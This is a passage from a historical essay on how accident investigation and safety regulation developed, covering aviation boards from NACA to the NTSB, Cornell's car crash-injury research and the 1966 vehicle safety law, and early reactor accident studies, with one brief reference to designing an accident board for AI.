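The committee attributed 75 percent of the crash to the pilot because he had two chances to land safely and took neither. That figure is closer to a measure of blame than of cause. The crash required both the cracked gear, which caused the emergency, and the pilot's poor flying, and the committee could not have determined from the wreckage that one mattered three times as much as the other. The list of causes is more useful than the percentages because it points to closer inspection of gears and better training in how to avoid a stall.

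Critics objected at the time that two people might weight the same accident differently. According to Holloway and Johnson's *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, NACA replied in its revised report of 1930 that each member of the original committee had separately analysed the same six accident reports, and that their figures had differed very little from the average. This is some reassurance, but the members had spent months designing the scheme together. The numbers they agreed on may also have had no real meaning.

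The 1930 report also gave results for 1,432 military and 1,400 civil accidents. The committee attributed slightly less than half of each group to pilot error. A figure like this does not suggest much of a remedy on its own, as the committee had pointed out in 1928. When it sorted accidents by nature and result instead, it found that tail spins were by far the most common kind of fatal accident, which gave designers and flying instructors a specific problem to work on. The statistics on causes had hidden this problem because they counted both spins and clumsy landings as pilot error.

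Holloway and Johnson compare the scheme with later practice and find that much of it survives. The modern definition of an accident is longer but has much the same effect, and investigators still group similar crashes to find common problems. Bodies such as the NTSB separate causes from contributing factors, but investigators have largely stopped assigning percentages to them, although civil courts may still divide liability that way. Modern boards also employ psychologists and other specialists in human performance, who may spend many pages on why a pilot misread a situation that NACA's form would have recorded as an "error of judgment".

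NACA hoped that one system would cover both military and civil flying, but this has not happened. NACA also dropped its near-miss class in the 1936 revision.

### The Rockne crash and the secrecy of findings

The Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to publish the causes of accidents. According to Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000), MacCracken did so at first, but the aviation industry protested. The Branch then switched to publishing statistics twice a year. These gave the percentage of accidents from each type of cause, such as engine failure, but did not explain why a particular airliner had crashed.

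The department had serious arguments for secrecy. It could not force witnesses to testify, so it relied on voluntary statements, which people might withhold if their words could end up in a lawsuit. Senator Hiram Bingham described a crash that had baffled investigators until a friend of the dead pilot told them, in confidence, that the two men had been drinking. MacCracken also worried that a board facing public criticism would be tempted to record a cause as unknown.

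But the Commerce Secretary told a Senate committee that he had disclosed the causes of an accident to the airline, and senators asked why the victims' families could not have the same information. The Commerce Department's duty to promote aviation also interfered with its investigations. After a crash near Fairfax Airport in January 1930, airline employees destroyed the wreckage overnight with a department supervisor's permission. The supervisor explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," and said that a wreck lying about made a bad impression.

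In February 1930 the Attorney General advised that statistics were enough to satisfy the law. The Senate disagreed, and in May it voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of every accident since 1926.

On 31 March 1931 a Fokker airliner belonging to Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people on board. One of them was Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame and a national hero. The department gave way to public pressure and began to publish what its inspectors thought, with embarrassing results. On 3 April, before investigators had found the propeller hub, it suggested that ice had broken a propeller and that the resulting vibration had shaken off the wing. Investigators then found the hub in the ground beneath where they had dug out the engine, with the propeller still attached.

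On 8 April the department offered a new explanation, that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments in cloud and he had lost his bearings, gone into a dive and overstressed the wing by pulling out too sharply. Later, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Branch attributed the crash to a flaw in the aircraft's design and banned the model from carrying passengers until the flaw was corrected.

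The Fokker's wing had a wooden frame with a plywood skin glued over it. Damp could weaken the glue, and an inspector could not see the joints inside without opening the skin. An unsafe wing might therefore pass an ordinary inspection, much as a boiler of poor iron could look sound from outside. After the crash, the Branch required owners to have these wings inspected internally before the aircraft carried passengers again. The work was expensive, which gave airlines another reason to change to all-metal aircraft.

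The department had warned that its first statement was not an official finding, and publishing it let newspapers see when the evidence changed. Had the department kept its conclusions secret, fewer people would have known that the propeller theory was wrong. The changing explanations therefore do not show that publication was a mistake, but they are a good reason not to name a cause three days after a crash.

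Randy Johnson gives the newspapers much of the credit for ending the secrecy. They kept attention on the subject, but the Senate had already forced the department to hand over its older findings. The Branch's head, Clarence Young, had said in August 1930 that its position was "rapidly becoming untenable". The Rockne crash probably brought forward a change that was already likely.

Congress settled the dispute in 1934 by addressing the department's strongest objection. It allowed the department to summon witnesses and publish its findings, but barred lawyers from using those findings as evidence in lawsuits. The NTSB's findings of probable cause are still published under the same restriction, and anyone designing an accident board for AI would have to decide whether to restrict the use of its findings in a similar way.

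### The Cutting crash and the separation of investigators from regulators

Publication did not solve the problem of a department investigating accidents it might have helped to cause. In 1935 the crash of a TWA airliner killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, mainly blamed the airline. A separate congressional investigation drew attention to the Bureau's own procedures and navigation aids.

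Congress concluded that the Bureau was reluctant to admit that its rules might have contributed to accidents, and that it was too close to airlines and manufacturers to be objective. Congress was not neutral either, having just lost one of its own members. But its criticism could be right even if everyone in the Bureau was honest, because an official who helped set up a radio beacon may sincerely find the airline's mistakes easier to see than the beacon's faults.

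The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents and recommend ways of preventing them, free from pressure by industry or government. In 1940 President Roosevelt reorganised aviation regulation and replaced the Air Safety Board with a new Civil Aeronautics Board, which both investigated accidents and wrote the safety rules. A separate agency ran air traffic control and enforced the rules. The new board could criticise the air traffic controllers with some detachment, but accident investigators were again judging their own agency's rules.

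After a series of midair collisions, Congress moved rule-making to a new Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in 1958 and left investigation with the board. Investigators had attributed the collisions partly to separate military and civil air traffic control systems operating in the same airspace.

The NTSB took over accident investigation in 1967. It was meant to act independently, but it was part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. According to the NTSB's official history, Congress removed it from the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from any other federal agency.

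A fully independent board came nearly half a century after the Air Commerce Act. The case for independent investigators is strong, but it rests largely on episodes like the Cutting inquiry, because nobody has run a controlled comparison with dependent ones.

### The Comet inquiry

Independence does not help investigators much if they cannot examine the evidence. In 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba and fell into the sea, killing all 35 people on board. The airline withdrew its Comets and modified them to deal with several possible causes, including fire. It put them back into service in March, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. The modifications had been guesses, and evidently they had not fixed the real cause.

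The government gave the technical investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, its main aeronautical laboratory. The Royal Navy raised much of the Elba aircraft from the seabed, and engineers at Farnborough fitted the pieces together to find out where the break-up had started. The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover.

Meanwhile, the engineers tested the theory that the cabin had failed from metal fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loads. A jet flies so high that its cabin has to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside, so every flight stretches the metal a little. The engineers put a Comet that had been in service into a large tank, filled the cabin with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. Like the steamboat inspectors, they used water so that the cabin would not explode when it failed, which let them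 see where the crack had begun.

The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had made in service. The crack had started at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall. A piece of the Elba aircraft's roof then showed signs of fatigue at the corner of a small window for radio aerials.

The tank test and the wreckage were more convincing together than either would have been alone. The test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue, but not that one had done so over Elba. Investigators could see from the wreckage where metal had broken, but without the test they might have argued for years about which break came first. The court of inquiry, under Lord Cohen, accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash and thought it had probably caused the Naples crash too. Accident statistics could have contributed very little, since there were so few Comets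 and so few similar crashes to compare.

The inquiry also uncovered a problem with the manufacturer's tests, which were extensive and done in good faith but gave the wrong answer. De Havilland had put a section of cabin through many thousands of pressure cycles without a failure of this kind. But its engineers had earlier exposed that section to a much higher pressure, which had probably made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than it was in the cabins passengers flew in.

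### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest US air accident since 2001. After a year's work the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). It addressed 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army.

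The investigation shows how much a board can learn from one accident. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, presented its analysis to the Senate in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The investigators ruled out fatigue, weather, mechanical failure and a shortage of controllers. They found that the helicopter's crew had missed part of a vital instruction to pass behind the jet because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds during the instruction. About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's crew received an automatic warning, but only the words "Traffic, traffic". The system did not tell them to climb or descend because its designers had disabled such instructions close to the ground to avoid false alarms.

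The NTSB looked beyond the actions of the crews and the controller and asked why the two aircraft were so close to begin with. A helicopter on the approved route, flying at the maximum altitude of 200 feet along the river's eastern shore, would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the board's finding of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so near a runway approach. In 1935, the Bureau of Air Commerce would probably not have blamed its own decisions in this way.

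In this case the danger was visible in data collected before the accident, but records of near misses are useful only if someone is responsible for reviewing them. Radar records from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 encounters in which helicopters on two of the area's routes came within 500 feet of an airplane. Pilots had also filed 85 reports of close calls near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. FAA officials admitted to the board that they had missed these signs. The FAA had not used the radar data to track such encounters before the accident, and airlines and the Army had little or no access to it.

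The NTSB had also recommended a remedy years before the Washington collision. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry equipment called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. A companion system, ADS-B In, receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them, but the FAA did not require it. After two sightseeing planes collided in midair in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require the displays for air tours in busy areas, and it repeated the request in October 2023. In November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them for now.

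The board's simulation suggests that ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction and distance, and again at 35 seconds. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that Homendy said the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried this equipment. The board's written finding is only that better information "could have enabled" the crew to act earlier. That seems the safer claim, because a simulation cannot show what two busy pilots would have done, though an extra 40 seconds is a long time in a situation like this.

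The FAA acted quickly on some of the board's advice after the crash. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close part of the helicopter route whenever jets were using the conflicting runway. Three days later the FAA removed that section from its charts altogether. The closure was local and cost little, and 67 people had just died. A nationwide requirement for new equipment affected many more owners and met more resistance.

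The NTSB's 82 percent success rate counts a small change of procedure the same as a national equipment rule, and it does not measure how many people died while a recommendation was pending.

Congress has since tried to turn the advice into law. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Some members of the House objected to the cost for owners of small planes. Homendy replied that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, though fitting the system to an airliner costs about $50,000. The House worked on its own bill, the ALERT Act. In February, the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that it could not support that bill as introduced, partly because the bill did not require ADS-B In for all the aircraft the board had named. Both chambers passed bills but did not agree on a single text.

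Negotiators reached a partial deal on 17 November 2026. It covered airliners and other civilian aircraft but left the military's obligations open, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026). This was a large gap, since the Army aircraft in the collision had not been broadcasting its position.

On 7 December the House and Senate committees announced a final agreement that includes the military. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), all aircraft in crowded airspace would have to carry systems that help pilots locate nearby traffic, except on special high-security missions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that routine and training flights would no longer qualify for the military's exemption from broadcasting. The bill was not yet law, but committee leaders expected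 to attach it to a large package of year-end legislation. The FAA would then have a year to update its rules on the exemption to match.

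## Injury records and crash tests: automotive research before 1966

An accident board tries to find out what caused a crash, but in the 1940s and 1950s a few researchers began to ask instead what had injured the people inside. The two questions can have different answers. A driver may run off the road because he is drunk, but die because his door flies open and he lands on his head. Staying sober would have saved him, and a stronger door lock might have too. The lock is more practical because a carmaker can fit it to every car without having to change how drivers behave.

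### De Haven's study of falls

Hugh De Haven, an American inventor who never finished his engineering degree, became interested in injuries after a midair collision in 1917. He was serving with the Royal Flying Corps in Canada when two training aircraft collided, and he was the only survivor. Ramsey's *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (2015) recounts that he spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other crash victims. He came to believe that engineers could have prevented many crash injuries if they had known enough about them, although most people attributed survival to luck.

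He took up the subject again in 1935, after seeing a car accident that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs ten feet onto foam, studied the head injuries of people who had fallen, and collected newspaper reports of remarkable escapes. In 1942 he published an analysis of eight people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He worked out each person's landing speed and stopping distance from evidence such as the depth of the dent they left in earth or sheet metal.

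The stopping distance matters because it determines how violently a body slows down. If the body slows at a constant rate, the deceleration is

a = v² / 2d

where v is the speed at impact and d is the stopping distance. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. A passenger without a belt keeps moving at that speed until he hits the dashboard. If the hard metal stops his head in two inches (a sixth of a foot), the deceleration is 44² ÷ (2 × 1/6), or about 5,800 feet per second squared. That is 180 times the acceleration of gravity, written 180 g. If a belt holds him to his seat while the front of the car crumples by two feet, the deceleration is 44² ÷ (2 × 2), or 484 feet per second squared, which is only 15 g. He was travelling at the same speed, but stopping over twelve times the distance cut the deceleration to a twelfth.

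Deceleration in a real crash is uneven, so its peak is higher than the average. Injury also depends on how much of the body takes the load, so a wide strap across the hips does less harm than a knob against the forehead. De Haven concluded that people could survive about 200 g very briefly if the force acted across the body and not along it. He thought designers could prevent many injuries, in cars as well as aircraft, by spreading the force and lengthening the stop.

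De Haven studied only eight cases, and he picked them because the people survived, so his study could not show how likely anyone was to survive such a fall. In 1963 the FAA published a study of 137 survivors, chosen from about 12,000 falls, which had the same limitation. But De Haven was arguing against a belief that such impacts were always fatal, and a few survivors were enough to disprove it.

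New York's chief medical examiner raised a more serious objection in 1941, saying that no two people were alike, so nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another. De Haven needed a large number of cases to answer this. His paper helped him get them, because it drew the attention of prominent medical researchers and led to the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell University's medical college, which he directed. The project began in March 1942 according to Ramsey, but in 1940 according to Ronan (1979) in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation. The project dealt at first with aircraft, and in 1953 it reported on how safety belts had protected 1,039 survivors of light plane crashes.

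### Cornell's crash records

The idea of keeping similar records for cars came partly from Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police. In 1949 he started a project in which officers recorded exactly how people had died in crashes they might have survived. Two years later the insurer Liberty Mutual and the seat belt maker Hickok asked Cornell to study how car crashes injure people. The resulting programme, Automotive Crash Injury Research, began collecting cases in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina in 1953. By 1956 it covered 14 states and the city of Minneapolis.

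The US Army's Surgeon General paid for much of the work, through a medical board that advised the armed forces, and the National Institutes of Health also contributed. The programme was therefore largely a commissioned investigation, but the car industry paid for it too. Ford offered a large grant in 1955. John Moore, who had succeeded De Haven as director, refused money from only one company because it might make the results look biased, so Ford's safety engineer arranged for him to approach the other carmakers. Chrysler agreed to match Ford's grant, but General Motors (GM) refused, even after Moore appealed to its president. Ronan reports that Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, which was half the programme's budget.

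Carmakers had an interest in the results, which is a reason for some caution. But the programme's best-known finding, that car doors flew open in crashes, reflected badly on them.

The programme relied on two forms for each crash. A state trooper recorded the speed, the type of collision and where everyone sat, and photographed the car. A doctor described each person's injuries. Cornell's staff matched the two forms, checked them for errors and transferred the information to punch cards. According to Bross's *How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half* (1960), a car entered the main sample only if it crashed in a chosen area, troopers investigated, and somebody inside was hurt.

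These records soon contradicted a popular belief that people were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. Tourin's *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (1958) covered 3,261 cars carrying 7,337 people. Nearly 14 percent of the occupants were thrown completely out through a door. Of these, 12.1 percent died, compared with 2.5 percent of those who stayed inside.

This does not mean that keeping everyone inside would have prevented four fifths of the deaths among people thrown out, because doors open more often in violent crashes, which would have killed some of those people anyway. Tourin therefore compared people who were thrown out with people who stayed inside, matching them by seat and crash severity. Among front-seat passengers in "moderately severe" crashes, for example, 6 of the 578 who stayed inside died. At that rate, about one of the 115 who were thrown out would have died, but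 14 did.

Across all seats and grades of severity, 53 of the people thrown out would have been expected to die if they had stayed inside, but 121 died. Without adjusting for seat and severity, the expected number would have been only about 24, which would have overstated the benefit of staying inside by around 40 percent. The difference of 68 deaths was still a quarter of all 268 deaths in the sample. Tourin estimated that preventing ejection across the country would save about 5,500 lives a year.

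The adjustment depended on how well staff could judge a crash's severity from the damage to the car. If the crashes that threw people out were worse than they looked, the estimate was too high. But the finding held up when Bross divided a later sample by type of collision, speed and seat. None of the 180 combinations showed a significant advantage to being thrown out, although many contained few people.

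Huelke and Gikas (1966) also showed the danger of ejection in a separate study, *Ejection*. They went to the scenes of 139 fatal accidents and found that ejection was the leading cause of death, accounting for 48 of 177 deaths, or 27 percent. In Tourin's sample, 45 percent of the dead had been thrown out. Newer door locks may explain part of the gap, as may the fact that more than 90 percent of Cornell's accidents happened on country roads.

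Cornell's sample included only crashes in which somebody was hurt, which caused a different problem. Suppose a new dashboard halved both the number of deaths and the number of crashes in which anyone was injured. The proportion of people killed in the sample would stay the same, and the dashboard would appear useless. The sample was good for comparing injuries within a set of bad crashes, but it could miss the benefit of a design that prevented injury altogether. It also made driving alone look more dangerous than it was, because a lone driver could enter the sample only by getting hurt, so Tourin listed lone drivers separately.

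### From injury records to a new door lock

The work on door locks included finding a fault, changing the design and checking the result. Cornell reported in 1954 that one or both front doors had opened in about 44 percent of the cars in its sample. The following August, Science News' *1956 Cars Will Have Safety Door Latches* (1955) announced the industry's response, which no law required.

The old locks kept the latch engaged when a crash pushed it up, down or sideways. But a crash can also twist the car's frame and pull the two halves of the lock apart from front to back. The new locks had a metal stop that resisted this movement.

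Carmakers found in their own tests that the new door locks held better. Garrett's *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (1962) compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones to see whether the locks also worked on the road. In similar accidents, doors opened 33 percent less often in the newer cars, and 40 percent fewer people were thrown out. Dangerous and fatal injuries fell by 12 percent. The newer cars differed in other ways too, but people who stayed inside were hurt about as badly in them as in the older cars, which suggests that the locks, rather than some other improvement, reduced the injuries.

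Garrett found that people thrown out of the newer cars were more likely to suffer dangerous or fatal injuries than people thrown out of the older ones. This was because the new locks held in milder crashes, so most of the remaining ejections happened in violent ones. An investigator who looked only at people thrown out might have concluded that the new locks made things worse.

Bross reported that the locks held only about 25 percent better when a car rolled over, and rollovers accounted for about half of the deaths among people thrown out. He suggested two reasons why the laboratory had missed this weakness. Engineers found it hard to reproduce the forces in a rollover, and the "hardtop" cars then in fashion had weaker roof supports, which let the frame twist more. Garrett estimated that the locks had achieved about a third of the reduction in injuries that would have come from keeping every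 door shut.

### Seat belts and steering columns

A seat belt also keeps people in the car, and it can slow them down with the car instead of letting them hit the dashboard. But researchers had trouble measuring the benefit because few people wore belts. An early study, which Ronan attributes to Ford, matched 81 cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them and found that belts cut the risk of injury by about 60 percent.

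A larger study by Cornell and California in 1960 gave a lower figure, a reduction of about 35 percent in major and fatal injuries. As much as two thirds of that reduction may have come from preventing ejection. Bross thought the study had failed to show that belts stopped people from hitting the inside of the car. These were lap belts, so a wearer's head and chest could still swing forward. Only about 3 percent of the 54,000 vehicles in the California data had belts, and about a third of the people with a belt available wore it. Belt wearers may also have been more careful drivers. The evidence for belts in cars was good by 1960, but less precise than the evidence about ejection.

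Cornell's researchers found that the steering wheel, the instrument panel and the windshield most often injured people who stayed inside the car. The rigid steering column was particularly dangerous in a head-on crash because it could move back towards the driver as he moved forward, stopping him over a very short distance. A column that collapses under load lets his chest slow down over a longer distance.

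Cornell could show that steering wheels injured drivers, but it could not yet evaluate collapsible steering columns as Garrett had evaluated locks, because American carmakers did not fit the columns widely until the 1967 models. Bross called the general task of removing such hazards "delethalization". He expected small details, such as the number of spokes in a steering wheel, to make a difference.

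### Rocket sleds, crash tests and cadavers

Crash records could show that a dashboard had broken someone's jaw, but researchers needed experiments to learn how much force a jaw could withstand.

The most famous experimenter was John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor who rode rocket sleds to find out how much deceleration a person could stand. According to the Stapp Association, his team made 32 runs with a dummy before his first ride in December 1947. By the following May he had made 16 rides facing backwards, at up to 35 g, twice the limit experts had set.

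The Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 10, 1954* records that Stapp reached 632 miles an hour that day and underwent a deceleration of 40 g. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, he stopped in 1.4 seconds. His average deceleration was therefore about 21 g, over roughly 650 feet. He could survive this because it is far gentler than hitting a dashboard at 30 miles an hour and stopping in two inches.

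Stapp's rides showed that a person in a good harness could survive forces that many people had assumed would kill, which strengthened the case for seat belts. But he was a fit volunteer in a military harness, and the purpose of the 1954 run was to study escape from fast aircraft. The run could not show how an elderly passenger wearing only a lap belt would fare in a car crash.

The Air Force extended the work to cars because it had found that car crashes sent more of its people to hospital than anything else. Stapp ran its automobile programme, which paid the University of California and the University of Minnesota to carry out crash tests. Engineers put instruments and dummies in the cars to see what happened in the fraction of a second after impact, which troopers could not reconstruct afterwards. Garrett pointed out that it was hard to repeat a rollover exactly, and hard to tell from a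 damaged dummy how badly a person would have been hurt.

Tests on volunteers had to stop before serious injury, so researchers filled part of that gap by striking cadavers hard enough to break bones. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit had been measuring the force needed to fracture cadavers' skulls since about 1939. Lawrence Patrick, an engineering professor there, also tested milder impacts on himself. A cadaver cannot get concussion or tense its muscles, so its injuries are only a guide to those of a living person. Still, engineers needed such figures to decide how soft a dashboard had to be.

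Cornell and Liberty Mutual combined several of these ideas in a demonstration car. The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016) describes it as the result of five years' work intended to interest the public and carmakers in crash protection. The Rumpus' *What's Good for General Motors Was…* (2009) quotes De Haven comparing travel in an ordinary car to "shipping fragile, valuable objects loose inside a container". His team used two dummies, called Thin Man and Half Pint, to show what happened to people without belts.

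### Purchasing standards and the 1966 Act

The federal government first required crash protection in the vehicles it bought. *Public Law 88-515*, which President Johnson signed on 30 August 1964, required the government's new passenger vehicles to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, had a year to write the standards. In June 1965 it published a list of 17 items for 1967 models, according to *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (Weingroff, 2003). About half were meant to prevent crashes, such as dual brakes and backup lights, and one dealt with exhaust emissions. Most of the rest resembled what the injury researchers had been asking for.

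The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act followed on 9 September 1966 and covered all new cars, not just those the government bought. *This Day In History* notes that its standards were to begin with the 1968 model year. The Act required the Commerce Secretary to base the first standards on existing ones and to issue them by the end of January 1967. That left little time for new research, so it helped that the GSA had already turned much of the earlier research into requirements. The table matches four of these requirements to the research and to the rules for 1968 cars.

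| GSA requirement, 1965 | Main research behind it | Federal rule for 1968 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Safety door latches and hinges | Tourin's ejection figures; Garrett's comparison of locks | Latches and hinges must withstand set loads |
| Seat belt anchorages | Stapp's sled runs; the Cornell and California belt study | Belts at every seat, with strong anchorages |
| Impact-absorbing steering wheel and column | Cornell's injury records; De Haven's work on stopping distance | Limits on the force on the driver's chest and on how far the column moves back |
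| Padded dash and recessed controls | Cornell's injury records; head injury experiments | Padding in areas that heads are likely to hit |

These matches show how a finding became a rule that someone could check. The steering column standard, for instance, allowed the column to move back no more than five inches when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour, which a tester could measure without knowing anything about Cornell's punch cards. The matches do not prove that officials worked directly from the papers, since doctors and engineers had been recommending the same changes for years.

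Buying cars to a standard was a useful first step because it gave carmakers a specification and a reason to meet it, without requiring them to sell to the government. A company that had designed a safer steering column for government cars might well use it in others. A government can also take this step when the body that tests a technology has no power to regulate it.

But the government's influence as a customer had limits. Walberg (1968) reported that the GSA could pay no more than $1,500 for a new sedan and was getting too few bids, so it was considering smaller cars, possibly foreign ones. Once general rules existed, the purchasing standards also no longer went beyond them. In 1970 the NTSB urged the GSA to set tougher standards for government vehicles again, so that the Department of Transportation could learn from them before raising the requirements for everyone.

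President Johnson chose William Haddon to run the new safety agency. Haddon was a doctor who had published more than 40 works on accidents and safety. The agency still depended on the kind of evidence Cornell had collected. *A First Look* (Garrett, 1968) examined crashes of 1968 cars and found some improvements but also some new hazards. Researchers still dispute how many lives the rules saved.

### Why the rules took more than a decade

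Twelve years passed between Cornell's 1954 report and the Act, and about 40,000 Americans died on the roads each year. By the end of 1955, the American Medical Association, the American College of Surgeons and the National Safety Council had all recommended seat belts, and the surgeons had also asked for doors that stayed shut and interiors that absorbed energy. Lack of publicity was therefore not the main reason for the delay, though it may have been after the boiler report.

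One explanation is industry resistance, and there is good evidence of it at GM. In 1955 the carmakers' association formed a committee on seat belts under GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot. Ronan reports that the committee decided belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that it would be unethical to recommend them until more was known about the injuries they might cause. Ford and Chrysler would not accept these conclusions, and the association never published the committee's report.

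The committee had some reason to want more evidence. Most of the data on belts came from aircraft, and Moore himself declined to predict how many lives belts would save in cars. But the committee's evidence that belts caused harm was poor. Gandelot relied on experiments at Ohio State University in which researchers dropped drugged dogs in a cage, held by window-washers' belts across their stomachs. GM had also refused to help pay for Cornell's research, which could have answered the question.

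GM's resistance is only part of the explanation, because the whole industry changed its door locks within about a year. A new lock was fairly cheap and did not require drivers to do anything differently, whereas a front pair of seat belts cost Ford's customers about $30 and people had to remember to fasten them.

Carmakers also argued that safety did not sell, and pointed to Ford's 1956 campaign advertising seat belts, stronger door locks and padding. The Federal Highway Administration repeats the usual account, that the car sold badly and the industry stopped advertising safety. Ronan disagrees, noting that one in seven buyers ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected. Both may be right, since a popular option does not necessarily sell a car. Even so, six in seven buyers did not order belts, which suggests that voluntary sales would have taken a long time to protect most people.

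Another explanation is that officials blamed drivers. Federal campaigns concentrated on education, law enforcement and better roads, and left most of the work to the states. This suited carmakers. In 1961 GM's president, John Gordon, called the idea of designing cars to make collisions harmless a mixture of "defeatism and wishful thinking". But many people outside the industry also blamed drivers. President Truman complained in 1946 that some states would sell a driving licence to anyone with 25 cents. Bross compared blaming drivers to blaming the plague on sin. He argued that once a crash had begun, the driver's behaviour made little difference and the injuries depended on physics and biology.

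Officials also had figures suggesting that their approach was working. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 12 in 1941 to about 5 in 1960. Officials could not tell from this how many deaths better cars would have prevented, but the falling rate gave them little reason to change their approach. The National Safety Council then reported a rise from 5.3 in 1962 to 5.7 in 1964, when nearly 48,000 people died. Senator Abraham Ribicoff quoted these figures in March 1965 when he opened a year of hearings on the government's role in traffic safety.

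Political pressure probably explains the timing of the Act better than any new discovery does. Steamboat explosions pushed Congress to act because they killed scores of people at once, while car crashes killed far more in total but usually one or two at a time. Truman said in 1947 that a year's road deaths would have shocked the world if they had all happened in one town.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, did much to provoke the outrage that had been missing. In 1964 and 1965 he wrote a report on highway safety for the Labor Department, which attracted almost no attention. In November 1965 he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of knowingly neglecting safety. GM had private detectives investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to Ribicoff's subcommittee. The scandal made the book famous. Both houses of Congress then passed the safety bill unanimously. According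 to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*, by the time Johnson signed it, carmakers said they supported the law as long as the standards were "reasonable".

The government could have acted on at least some of the research without waiting for a scandal. In spring 1955 the medical board that sponsored Cornell's work recommended belts in all military vehicles. The GSA had been allowed since 1949 to specify safety equipment in the cars it bought, but it asked only for equipment that manufacturers already offered. It could have demanded more a decade earlier without any new law.

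## Calculating accidents in advance: the reactor safety studies

Nuclear engineers had no records comparable to the thousands of car crashes that Cornell's researchers could learn from, because no commercial reactor in the United States had yet released a large amount of radioactivity. The government therefore paid for studies of accidents that had not happened, which makes reactors the closest historical case to advanced AI.

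These studies came after regulation had begun, though. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a committee to review reactor safety in 1947. When the most important study appeared in 1975, about 50 commercial reactors were already running under licence. The studies changed how officials regulated reactors, but officials never held up reactors until the studies were finished.

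*WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the older approach. Officials listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a major pipe break, and required designers to show that a plant could cope with them. They decided what was credible by engineering judgment, without calculating probabilities. For example, a plant had to withstand the loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike.

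### The Brookhaven study of 1957

In the mid-1950s Congress was considering what became the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident and committed the government to covering part of the damage. Congress needed to know how large that damage could be, so Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated it for the Atomic Energy Commission. According to its abstract, the resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), calculated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat.

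In the Brookhaven report's worst case, the reactor would lose its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and containment building would both fail. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* cites an estimate of up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

Calculating an upper limit made sense for a law about compensation, but it was a poor measure of how dangerous a reactor is. A reactor would kill more than three people a year on average if such an accident happened once in a thousand years of operation, but only about one person every 300 years if it happened once in a million. The Brookhaven team had no method for telling these cases apart. The AEC polled experts and settled on odds of around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Some of the experts refused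 to give a number because they thought it would suggest that the odds could be known.

In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update. At least one member expected newer safety systems to improve the results, but they got worse because reactors were now larger and contained more radioactive material. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage.

The AEC then tried to put these figures in context by estimating how likely a major accident was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that a contractor used the limited operating records to estimate that one would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean up to two a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The first figure was at least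 200,000 times the second. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

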